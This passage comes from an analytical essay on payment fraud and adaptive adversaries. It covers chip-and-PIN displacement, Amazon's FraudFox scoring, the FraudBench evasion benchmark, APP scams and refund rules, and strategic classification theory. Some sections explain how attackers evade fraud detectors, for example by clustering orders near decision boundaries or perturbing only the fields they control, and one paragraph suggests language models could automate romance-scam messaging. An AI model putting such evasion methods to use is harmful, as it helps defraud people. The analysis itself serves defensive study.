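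The table shows UK losses from counterfeit cards and from card-not-present fraud, which covers purchases by internet, phone and mail. The figures up to 2008 come from APACS, then the UK payments association, as published by Electronic Payments International. The 2010 figures appear in PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and the later ones come from UK Finance.

| Year | Counterfeit cards (£ million) | Card not present (£ million) |
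|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 |
| 2005 | 96.8 | 183.2 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 |

Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that card-not-present fraud rose 29% between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. APACS thought chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online. This is displacement, the movement of fraud to a channel, target or method that the defence does not cover.

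Some criminals moved their fraud abroad instead. Counterfeit losses fell in 2005 but passed their 2004 level by 2007. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reports that fraud in other countries had nearly doubled in two years, as criminals used stolen British card details where terminals still read the stripe. Counterfeit losses declined after 2008 as fewer places accepted copied cards. According to UK Finance, this decline followed the spread of chip terminals around the world.

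Displacement does not explain all of the growth in card-not-present fraud. Between 2004 and 2008, card-not-present losses rose by about £178 million, while losses on lost and stolen cards fell by only about £60 million. Online shopping was also growing, so card-not-present fraud would probably have increased even without the chip. Total card fraud reached £609.9 million in 2008, but it fell from 0.14% to 0.12% of card spending over those four years. Both kinds of fraud in the table were lower in 2010 than in 2008, so criminals were not simply moving a fixed amount of theft from one channel to another.

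The same shift happened in the United States a decade later. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate hardly changed, going from 13.55 to 13.46 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The timing is consistent with criminals moving from copying cards to remote fraud, but one year of data cannot show how much of the remote fraud they committed.

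Chip cards were less effective in the United States than in the EEA. In an analysis of debit card payments by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, counterfeit fraud fell as a share of in-person spending between 2015 and 2021 only on single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, which have traditionally required a PIN. It did not fall on dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard. In 2023, counterfeit fraud was 2.2 basis points of in-person spending on single-message networks and 8.0 on dual-message networks. In-person fraud of all kinds came to 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks, about twenty times the rate for cards in the EEA. The chip worked the same way in both places, so the difference probably comes from the surrounding rules, such as whether shops ask for a PIN and how readily they still accept the magnetic stripe.

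Remote payments may have stayed vulnerable to fraud for so long partly because of who bore the losses. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost of chip and PIN in Britain at £1–2 billion. It suggests that banks accepted this cost because they tended to bear the losses from in-person fraud. Losses from remote fraud were spread over many merchants, none of which could have organised a comparable defence.

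Banks later added a second check to many online payments, such as a one-time passcode sent to the cardholder's phone. European rules call this strong customer authentication. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that it remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards. Fraud across all types of payment was steady at about 0.002% of value in 2024, although the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a rate 17 times higher for cross-border card payments, and, as with the chip, fraud is heaviest where the defence does not apply.

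Criminals also get around the passcodes by tricking people into reading them out. According to UK Finance, they use the codes to make single purchases or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The bank then sees a payment that has passed its strongest check. Remote purchases accounted for 71% of UK card fraud losses in 2025.

The average loss in a remote-purchase fraud case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. UK Finance attributes the lower average to the extra authentication. Smaller payments are also less likely to look unusual, so some thieves may be choosing amounts that detectors tend to let through.

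### Combining risk scores at Amazon

Online shops see the same behaviour in their orders. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to accept and which to send to human investigators. The system adjusts when thieves test the shop's limits and when the number of investigators changes.

FraudFox does not produce its own evidence of fraud. It starts from the risk scores of several existing detectors, which the paper calls oracles, and combines them into one probability:

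p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

Each x is a score from one oracle, and each w is the weight that FraudFox gives that oracle. The weights need to change because an oracle that was reliable last month may be useless once thieves learn to avoid it.

The system adjusts them with an extended Kalman filter, a version of a method from 1960 that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. In this case, the moving target is the best set of weights. When the true label z of an order arrives, with 1 for fraud and 0 for honest, the update is:

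new w = old w + a × K × (z − p)

The term z − p is the size of the mistake. The Kalman gain, K, sets how far each weight moves, and it is larger for weights that are more uncertain. If FraudFox gives an order a 20% probability of fraud and the order is fraudulent, the mistake is 0.8. With a = 1, an oracle's weight then rises by 0.4 if its gain is 0.5, but by only 0.08 if its gain is 0.1.

In an ordinary Kalman filter, a is 1, and uncertainty about the weights falls with each label. After years of data, the filter would hardly respond to a new kind of fraud. FraudFox can use a larger value. The change in uncertainty is proportional to a(a − 2), which is −1 when a is 1 and 3 when a is 3, so uncertainty grows in the second case. The next labels then move the weights further, and the influence of old orders fades.

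The measure against gaming decides which labels matter most. Butler and colleagues observe that people planning fraud "poke" at a system to find gaps, and that their orders then gather just on the safe side of the boundary between acceptance and investigation. FraudFox gives each labelled order an importance weight:

γ = β × e^(−αD)

D is the order's distance from the boundary, and α and β are settings that the operator chooses by trial. With α = 2, an order at a distance of 1 counts 14% as much as an order on the boundary. A cluster of missed frauds just below the boundary therefore changes the weights quickly. The rule could also give an attacker more influence over training, since placing and paying for honest orders near the boundary would supply the examples that count most. The paper does not test this.

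The boundary itself comes from a comparison of costs. Let v be an order's price, s its probability of fraud, m the profit margin and d the share of the price that the shop loses on an undetected fraud. An investigation costs c, and bothering an honest customer costs a further f. The expected profit from each choice is:

accept: vm(1 − s) − vds

investigate: −c − f(1 − s)

The shop should accept the order when the first is greater, which is when:

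s < (c + f + vm) / (v(m + d) + f)

Suppose the margin is 10%, the loss on a fraud is 90% of the price, an investigation costs $5 and an annoyed customer costs $10. The shop should then accept a $50 order if the probability of fraud is below 33%. The limit falls to 13% for a $500 order and 10.3% for a $5,000 order, and the shop should accept every order under about $5.56. The graph of the limit against price is a hyperbola, which Amazon approximates with straight lines. Butler and colleagues contrast this with the simpler rule of investigating whenever v × s is large, which would hold up almost every expensive order from honest customers.

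This result assumes that the shop loses the sale, and therefore the profit, when it sends an honest order to an investigator. If the investigator cleared the customer and the sale went ahead, the limit would be (c + f) / (vd + f). It would fall to 3.3% for the $500 order and 0.33% for the $5,000 order, so the shop would investigate many more of the expensive purchases. The right version depends on how many honest customers give up while they wait.

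FraudFox has to fit the number of investigators available. It tries many combinations of its settings and records the number of investigations and the value of fraud caught per investigation for each. It discards any combination that another one beats on both measures. The remaining combinations form the Pareto front, and managers can choose among them when staffing changes. For example, a combination that leads to 1,000 investigations catching $60 of fraud each and one that leads to 2,000 catching $45 each could both remain. One that leads to 1,500 catching $40 each would be discarded because the 2,000-investigation combination is higher on both measures.

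Butler and colleagues report that losses fell visibly after FraudFox went live, citing a smoothed graph of missed fraud with and without the system. The paper gives no amount saved, false-positive rate or count of investigations, and does not explain how Amazon estimated what losses would have been without FraudFox. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much it helped or how it affected honest customers.

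The paper's other test uses artificial data with two oracles, one nearly perfect and one nearly random, whose accuracies suddenly swap. After the swap, a model with fixed weights kept making large errors. Both versions of FraudFox recovered, and the one that forgot old data recovered faster. This shows that the update works after an abrupt change, but the change did not come from an opponent watching the system. Like any other detector, FraudFox also has to wait for labels, however quickly it can process them.

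### Attacks that leave a valid payment

Tests of how well fraud detectors resist evasion often let the attacker make changes that would be impossible in practice. A common method makes small changes to the numbers in a record until the classifier's output changes. The altered record may describe a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard, which a payment system would reject before it reached a classifier.

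In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much limits on an attacker matter. They trained a small neural network on each of several public datasets and attacked it under three sets of rules. The first allowed any change within a fixed size. In the second, they repaired the record after every step, for example by making sure it listed only one card type. In the third, they also froze the fields that a real attacker could not alter, such as the bank's internal risk data.

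The table gives two results for three of the datasets. The first is PR-AUC, a ranking score that is 1 if the detector ranks every fraud above every legitimate record. A random ranking scores about the fraction of records that are fraudulent. The second result, in brackets, is the number of attacked records that were valid and changed the detector's classification, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Online payments | Simulated card payments | Loans |
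|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.308 |
| Unrestricted | 0.075 (0) | 0.005 (0) | 0.105 (3.7) |
| Repaired after each step | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.105 (2,071.0) |
| Repaired, with some fields frozen | 0.412 (4.3) | 0.501 (13.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |

On online payments, the unrestricted attack produced no valid records that evaded the detector, although it seemed to defeat the detector. Attackers who repaired their records succeeded about 94 times. When they were also limited to fields they could realistically change, they succeeded about four times in a test set of roughly 11,800 payments, and the detector's ranking score was almost as high as with no attack. Most of the information that revealed fraud was in fields the attacker could not change. Gmail gains a similar advantage from using a sender's reputation.

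The loan data gave the opposite result. The data covers loan defaults, so it isn't evidence about card fraud, but it shows how a common shortcut can mislead. Many researchers run an unrestricted attack and then discard the invalid records. Here, that would leave about four successes and make the model look safe. An attacker who followed the rules from the start, including the formula linking a loan's size, interest rate and instalments, succeeded more than 2,800 times. Borrowers supply some of the information that lenders rely on most, such as their income and the amount they want to borrow.

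The choice of test can also affect which detector a bank buys. Another attack on the online payments only needed to query the model. Against this attack, the neural network did best of three models and a widely used method based on decision trees did worst. The order reversed after Zeng and colleagues discarded invalid records. Training on attacked examples made the neural network more robust on all three datasets in the table, while cutting off extreme values gave no reliable protection.

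These figures measure the size of a change in statistical units and leave out the money a thief would lose by making it. Reducing a £1,000 purchase to £50 might be an easy way past a detector, but it gives up most of the proceeds. The benchmark also treats each dataset as fixed, so it does not show what happens when the bank retrains its detector or the thief tries again next month.

### What it costs to keep up

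British card fraud losses fell from 0.084% of card spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025, and the amount stolen was slightly lower even before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the share of attempted card fraud that the industry says it stopped rose from 61% to 69%. But the number of cards defrauded each year more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. Banks refund almost all of these customers, who still have to report the fraud and replace their cards.

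In the United States, by contrast, debit card fraud losses at large issuers rose from 7.8 basis points of spending in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025). The 2023 rate is about three times the recent British rate, although the two measures do not cover quite the same payments. American banks had access to the same learning methods, so machine learning alone cannot explain the better British record, and the rules on chips, PINs and passcodes probably account for much of it.

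The most recent spending figures come from a trade source, PYMNTS's *Fraud prevention costs outpace fraud losses*. It reports a July 2026 survey of 90 executives at US banks, credit unions and financial technology firms, covering all kinds of fraud. Losses averaged 0.58 basis points of the money these institutions moved, down from 0.81 in 2025 and almost the same as the 0.59 reported in 2024. Average spending on prevention meanwhile rose from $1.67 million to $4.35 million per institution.

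The institutions spent $2.27 on prevention for each dollar they still lost to fraud. PYMNTS describes this as spending $2.27 to stop each dollar lost, but the ratio counts only the losses that prevention failed to stop, so it would rise if prevention became more successful. Judging whether the money was well spent requires knowing how much fraud the institutions would have suffered without it. A constant loss rate could mean that the extra spending achieved little, or that it held back a large increase in attacks.

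The averages also combine institutions with very different results. At large banks, losses fell from $16.78 million per institution in 2025 to $9.00 million in 2026, and the loss rate fell from 3.58 to 1.13 basis points while spending stayed roughly flat. At neobanks (banks without branches) and financial technology firms, losses rose from $0.80 million to $2.84 million although spending more than quadrupled. PYMNTS concludes that fraud is moving to fast-growing institutions with weaker defences. If so, large banks' losses fell partly because fraud shifted to the newer firms' customers. The evidence is thin, because the earlier surveys had 200 respondents each and only some of the 90 in 2026 worked for large banks.

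The large banks' results are encouraging for Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, because these banks cut their losses without spending more. Li could point to the smaller firms, and to the chips and passcodes that people had to add because retraining a model could not have provided them. Almost every institution in the survey already used machine learning, but 50.6% of the money lost to fraud in 2026 went through a genuine login or involved manipulating a customer, sometimes into making the payment themselves. That share was 27.6% in 2024.

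## Scams in which the customer makes the payment

In an authorised payment scam, a fraudster deceives the account holder into making a payment. In Britain this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer "pushes" money to another account instead of letting a shop collect it from a card. Victims may pay for a car that does not exist, put savings into a fake investment, or move money to a "safe account" on the advice of someone pretending to work for their bank.

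Most card fraud detectors look for signs that someone other than the customer is using the account. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the customer makes the payment but is deceived about where the money is going or what it will buy, and the bank has no record of what the customer believes.

### Two payments of £2,000

Suppose £2,000 leaves an account for a payee the customer has never paid before. In one case, a thief has stolen the customer's password. In the other, the customer is paying for a holiday rental that a fraudster has advertised online.

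| What the bank can observe | Thief with a stolen password | Deceived customer |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Often new to the account | The customer's usual phone |
| Location | Often unfamiliar | The customer's home |
| Login | Correct, perhaps after failed attempts | Correct |
| One-time passcode | The thief has to steal it | The customer enters it |
| Payee | New | New |
| Amount | Often as much as the thief can take | A believable price for a holiday |
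| Answer if the bank calls | The customer denies making the payment | The customer confirms it |

The new payee and the amount are the only clues left in the second case, and honest customers often pay large sums to new payees. Comparing customers with their own past behaviour, as Fawcett and Provost did, may not help much. UK Finance reports that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average, usually starting with small ones. By the time the fraudster asks for a large sum, the detector may have learned to treat payments to that account as normal.

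The bank loses even more by no longer being able to rely on a phone call to check the payment. When a card is stolen, the cardholder can usually tell the bank whether a payment is fraudulent. A deceived customer confirms the payment, and if the bank records it as legitimate, it will train its next model on the wrong label.

These scams are also rare. In the year from October 2024, losses came to £116 for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the country's payments regulator. British card fraud came to about £570 per £1 million of spending in 2025. The two measures cover different things, but they suggest that false alarms are at least as serious a problem here as in card fraud.

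### What the bank can do, and what it learns

A bank that suspects a stolen card can refuse the payment, and the real cardholder will usually be grateful. In an APP scam, the customer wants the payment to go through. The bank can show a warning, hold the payment while a specialist calls, or refuse it, but the customer may insist. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that they try to "break the spell". This can be very hard. UK Finance describes criminals who pose as police and recruit the victim for an undercover investigation of their own bank branch. A victim who believes the staff are suspects has little reason to trust their warnings.

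It can also be unclear whether a payment was a scam. UK Finance gives the example of two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work. In April 2025 they came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Staff alerted the police, who found two people waiting outside in a van and arrested them on suspicion of fraud. The customers had made the earlier payments on a chip-and-PIN machine, so the bank's records would have shown ordinary payments to a roofer. Whether the payments were fraudulent depends on what the roofers intended, and the evidence of their intent includes the customers' account of a pushy cold call and the lack of a contract.

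British refund rules exclude civil disputes, such as an argument over poor work by a genuine builder. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months of these rules, and 301,500 were in scope (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Civil disputes are one of several reasons the other claims were out of scope.

Many victims never make a claim. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, only half sought their money back. Suppose a bank warns 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are being scammed, and 20 of those 50 cancel. If half of the remaining 30 later make a claim, the bank will record 15 scams. The 20 cancelled payments will look like those of customers who changed their minds for other reasons, and the 15 unreported scams will look like legitimate payments. The bank therefore cannot easily tell how well its warnings work. UK Finance estimates how much unauthorised fraud banks prevent, but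 not how much APP fraud they prevent.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria include well-defined outputs and clear feedback, and APP scams have neither. They also have at least three of the five characteristics that Li expects to make a task resist automation: adversaries, contested norms and consequences that are hard to reverse. Frontier Economics found that sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in reimbursable claims. APP fraud is therefore stronger evidence for Li's view than card fraud, where a cardholder can usually say whether a payment was theirs.

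### Rising losses in Britain and falling losses in America

UK Finance recorded 248,070 cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, up 7% from 2024, and losses of £576.4 million, up 19%. The number of payments rose by 21%, so the average case involved more payments. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million.

The gap between authorised and unauthorised losses narrowed further in the first half of 2026. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026) reports 138,345 APP cases, up 25% on the same period in 2025, and losses of £316 million, up 22%. Unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million. According to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), the industry body believes better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards scams in which the victim makes the payment. This would be displacement, but the totals cannot show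 whether the same criminals switched.

UK Finance divides APP fraud into two broad groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a legitimate recipient, but a criminal diverts the money. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be dishonest.

| Type of scam | Group | Losses in 2020 (£ million) | Losses in 2025 (£ million) | Average loss per case in 2025 |
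|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Payee | 109.4 | 221.5 | £14,900 |
| Purchase | Payee | 51.1 | 118.1 | £670 |
| Advance fee | Payee | 22.2 | 58.4 | £2,400 |
| Romance | Payee | 17.8 | 39.2 | £6,200 |
| Impersonating police or bank staff | Redirection | 90.9 | 55.5 | £9,200 |
| False or altered invoice | Redirection | 68.8 | 41.3 | £17,900 |
| Other impersonation | Redirection | 55.8 | 36.9 | £2,000 |
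| Impersonating a chief executive | Redirection | 4.8 | 5.6 | £28,000 |

Losses from malicious payees more than doubled over these five years, while losses from redirection fell by over a third.

The research firm Javelin estimated that scam losses in the United States fell by 45% in 2025, while more people became victims of new-account fraud, in which a criminal opens an account in someone else's name. Criminals may have moved from persuading victims to impersonating them, in which case the fall in scam losses would partly reflect a shift to another type of fraud.

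Definitions could explain much of the difference between the two countries. UK Finance counts cases that banks have confirmed, leaves out scams paid by card or in cash, and dates each loss by when the bank closed the claim. An estimate that covered other payment methods, or dated losses differently, could move in the opposite direction even if criminals behaved the same way. Within Britain, for example, Frontier Economics dated scams by when the victim paid and found a fall over roughly the period when UK Finance reported a rise.

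### What generative AI has changed

Generative AI can write phishing mail, imitate a voice or produce a fake video. UK Finance believes it has lowered the "barrier to entry" for criminals, according to LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026). This is the industry's judgement rather than a measurement. UK Finance's figures sort scams by type and by where they began, such as online or by phone, but not by whether the criminal used AI.

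Companies that sell fraud detection make stronger claims. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use AI to personalise and automate their attacks, and use deepfakes to open accounts. They also report a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, based on BioCatch's data. They attribute the rise to more manipulation of victims, but do not estimate how much of it involved AI. UK Finance's count of successful scams rose by only 7%. Banks may have stopped many more attempts, or BioCatch's way of counting attempts may exaggerate the increase.

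Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025, and cases fell by 23%. If AI imitation were the main cause of rising losses, these impersonation scams should be among the fastest-growing kinds. AI may still have made them more convincing while better defences and public warnings reduced them. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that customers start through other companies' apps, reports anecdotal evidence from firms that fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally changing.

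Language models may help criminals most in scams that require long conversations. A romance scammer may exchange messages with a victim for months, which limits how many victims one person can handle. A language model could write most of those messages, letting the same person deceive many more people. The bank would see more scam payments, but each would look much like earlier ones, so a payment detector would have no new pattern to learn.

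### Name checks, warnings and holds

Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest British banking groups, which handled about 90% of transfers, introduced it from 2020. If a criminal alters the account number on a solicitor's invoice, the check can reveal that the account belongs to someone else.

Losses from false invoices have fallen since then, and losses from police and bank impersonation fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall in impersonation to public campaigns and warnings shown during payment. The figures are consistent with this but do not show how much the campaigns, the warnings and the name checks each contributed.

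These defences do little against a fake investment company whose account is in the name the victim expects. The name check finds a match, which might even reassure the victim. UK Finance thinks people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

Banks also hold some payments for further checks. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had introduced holds for higher-risk payments, along with machine-learning models, clearer name-check messages and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. This is weak evidence that any single measure worked, because the firm made several changes at once and compared the result with its own forecast.

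Some banks used to intervene whenever a payment exceeded a fixed amount. They now also consider the type of scam and the customer's risk, which should reduce delays to legitimate payments. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks mainly affected risky groups of payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or foreign accounts. It found little evidence of wider harm to customers.

Trained staff can notice things that a payment record leaves out, such as roofers waiting outside. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect a customer is being scammed. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. But victims made only 1% of that year's APP scam payments in branches, and 79% through mobile banking, where no staff see the customer.

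### Making banks repay the victim

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected.

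Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. The main change was for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing when a fraudster used one of their accounts. They now had a financial reason to look for those accounts.

Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023, before firms had begun preparing for it. After adjusting for a summer peak in scams, it found that the value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments was 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to make recent months comparable with earlier ones.

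The rule applied to every firm at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it caused the fall comes from differences between firms. Among the firms studied, the five whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52–94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. The firms with the most to lose under the new rule therefore improved most. Some of this could be chance, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next. But the worst firms had rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, which is a large gap to attribute to chance.

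Late reporting explains part of the conflict with UK Finance's figures. Victims take about 18 months on average to report investment scams, according to data on 594 cases from Refundee, a firm that represents them. Many investment losses in UK Finance's 2025 total therefore probably date from before the rule. In LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026), UK Finance objects that counting losses by payment date is incomplete because it misses recent scams that victims have not yet recognised. An 18-month delay would also leave many victims without a right to a refund, since they have to claim within 13 months of paying.

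Late reporting is a less convincing explanation for the increase in 2026. Purchase scam losses rose by 24% in the first half of the year, and people usually notice soon when something they bought does not arrive. Frontier Economics' data, which end in September 2025, already show the number of scam payments rising again that spring and summer, mostly in low-value scams. The rule may have reduced fraud at first and then lost some of its effect as criminals adapted. It may also still be keeping losses lower than they would be without it.

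Some criminals seem to have moved to payments outside the rule. Personal customers' losses on international scam payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule.

These changes could cancel the rule's measured benefit. The £73 million reduction exceeds the £44–56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration, leaving a gain of £17–29 million. Frontier Economics estimates that scams not yet reported would add £18 million to the gain. But if the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international losses, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still considers a gain more likely, because it thinks fraud would have grown without the rule.

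Victims have been better protected since the rule took effect. Firms repaid 65% of all confirmed losses, up from 54% before. The Payment Systems Regulator reports 88% for the first 18 months because it counts only claims that qualified. There is little sign that refunds have made people careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed.

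Firms also disagree about what counts as careless. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others rejected none for that reason. The share of claimants they judged vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. Some of this variation may reflect differences between their customers, but a model trained on one firm's decisions would probably learn that firm's standards along with any facts about scams. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to the rule in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

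### Looking for the accounts that receive the money

A scam may be easier to detect from the receiving account than from the victim's payment. Fraudsters often use mule accounts, whose owners pass on stolen money for them or let them use the account. Each victim's transfer may look ordinary, but a mule account may receive money from many strangers and send it on almost immediately. If the money passes through several banks, each bank sees only part of the route, but the operator of the payment system can see all of it.

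The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, ran *Project Hertha* with the Bank of England to test whether this wider view helps. The researchers had no suitable set of real, labelled payments, so they used AI models to simulate a year of activity in the UK, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions at eight artificial banks. They then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten kinds, including some in which many accounts paid into one and others in which money travelled in a circle.

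Banks had all the data on their own customers, but the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. The researchers trained models on nine months of data containing seven kinds of scheme, then tested them on the next three months, which also included three new kinds. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The table shows the share of illicit accounts each model found.

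| Patterns | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Adding the payment system's scores helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more of those with new patterns. That is about five more of every hundred illicit accounts overall, and eight more of every hundred with new patterns. Even with the scores, banks missed about half of the illicit accounts.

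The best method gave each bank's model the system's score as an extra feature, so the model could learn when to rely on it. This worked much better than combining the bank's score with the system's. The system's scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and least with those that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash.

The operator can also choose how many accounts to flag. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alarms were false. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the alarms were false.

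Detection still depended on labels, even with network data. Models that looked for unusual activity without learning from past examples found only 6% of illicit accounts, while the payment system's model, which was trained on past examples, found 39%. The BIS Innovation Hub therefore proposes that banks regularly report the results of their investigations into flagged accounts. Those reports would often arrive late because they would depend partly on victims recognising a scam.

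Project Hertha tested the detection of money laundering, which can involve the proceeds of scams, but not whether a bank could stop a victim's payment. It left out business accounts. The model had not seen the new patterns before, but experts had designed them in advance, and no criminal changed a scheme after seeing which accounts the model flagged. Real launderers could use fewer accounts or move money through cash, and the system's scores helped least under those conditions. A newly opened mule account also shows no suspicious pattern until it has received some money, and by then its first victims have already paid.

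## Whether retraining catches up, in theory and in malware detection

When a bank retrains its fraud detector, criminals respond to the new version, and their response becomes part of the next round of training data. Theorists have worked out conditions under which this cycle stabilizes. Malware detection (telling harmful programs from harmless ones) provides some of the best data on how well retraining works in practice, because researchers know when each program appeared and can alter copies of it themselves.

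### Choosing a rule that people will respond to

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to help predict which applicants will succeed. But if parents knew the school counted books, they could fill the attic with books nobody reads, and the count would no longer predict much.

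In their model, a designer publishes a classifier f, which gives each person +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A person with true features x can present different features y instead, at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises the first term by 2, so a rejected person changes their features only if some acceptable set costs less than 2. The designer knows this in advance. If h(x) is the correct decision for a person with original features x, and Δ(x) is what the person ends up presenting, the designer wants the rule f that maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). The rule should give the right answer about the original features, even though it receives only the altered ones.

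Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the person being classified moves last, whereas in the main game of Dalvi and colleagues the filter did.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example of how a designer can use this. Suppose people with a score of at least 50 deserve acceptance, and anyone will raise their score by up to two points if that gets them accepted. A threshold of 50 would let in people with true scores as low as 48. A threshold of 52 would make every decision correct, because everyone who deserves acceptance can reach it and nobody else can. But people with true scores between 50 and 52 would have to make an effort to get what they already deserved.

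With many features, the best rule is much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each set of features has its own price however a person arrives at it, so going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra books cost. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule under separable costs is always a threshold, but calls the assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is also hard.

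Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They simulated the spammers' responses, using costs that roughly reflected lost revenue. Removing a link to malware, for example, had a high cost because the message is useless to the spammer without it. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers altered their reviews only a little and the cost estimates were well off.

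### When fraud fits the model

Loan applications fit the model fairly well. Applicants know roughly what lenders look for, and both good and bad borrowers adjust what they present.

Card fraud fits less well, but not because banks keep their classifiers secret. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from a classifier's decisions. It is pessimistic but sensible to assume that thieves know the rule.

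A bigger difficulty is that honest cardholders do not adjust to the threshold. The threshold of 52 worked because deserving people made the effort to reach it. A cardholder buying a sofa does not know that the payment scores 51, and would not change the purchase if they did. A bank that raised its threshold to stop thieves would refuse this payment, a false positive that the model does not account for.

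The bank also does not know how hard it is for a thief to change a payment. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who does not know people's true features or how hard it is for them to change what they present, and must learn from what they present over time. It compares the designer's average loss with what the best fixed classifier in hindsight would have lost, given that people would have responded differently to that classifier.

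Even this version assumes a single set of features. A thief who gives up on stolen cards and persuades customers to make the payments themselves is no longer choosing a better y in the same game. The theory therefore describes thieves who adjust the amount or timing of card payments much better than it describes displacement, where thieves switch to another kind of fraud.

### Retraining as a repeated process

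In strategic classification, the designer tries to find a good rule in advance, but most firms wait for people to respond and then retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this process in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, but the paper's results do not require the designer to know how hard it is for people to change their features.

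Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the firm deploys that model. Retraining picks the next model using data that the current one produced:

θ (next) = the θ′ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ)

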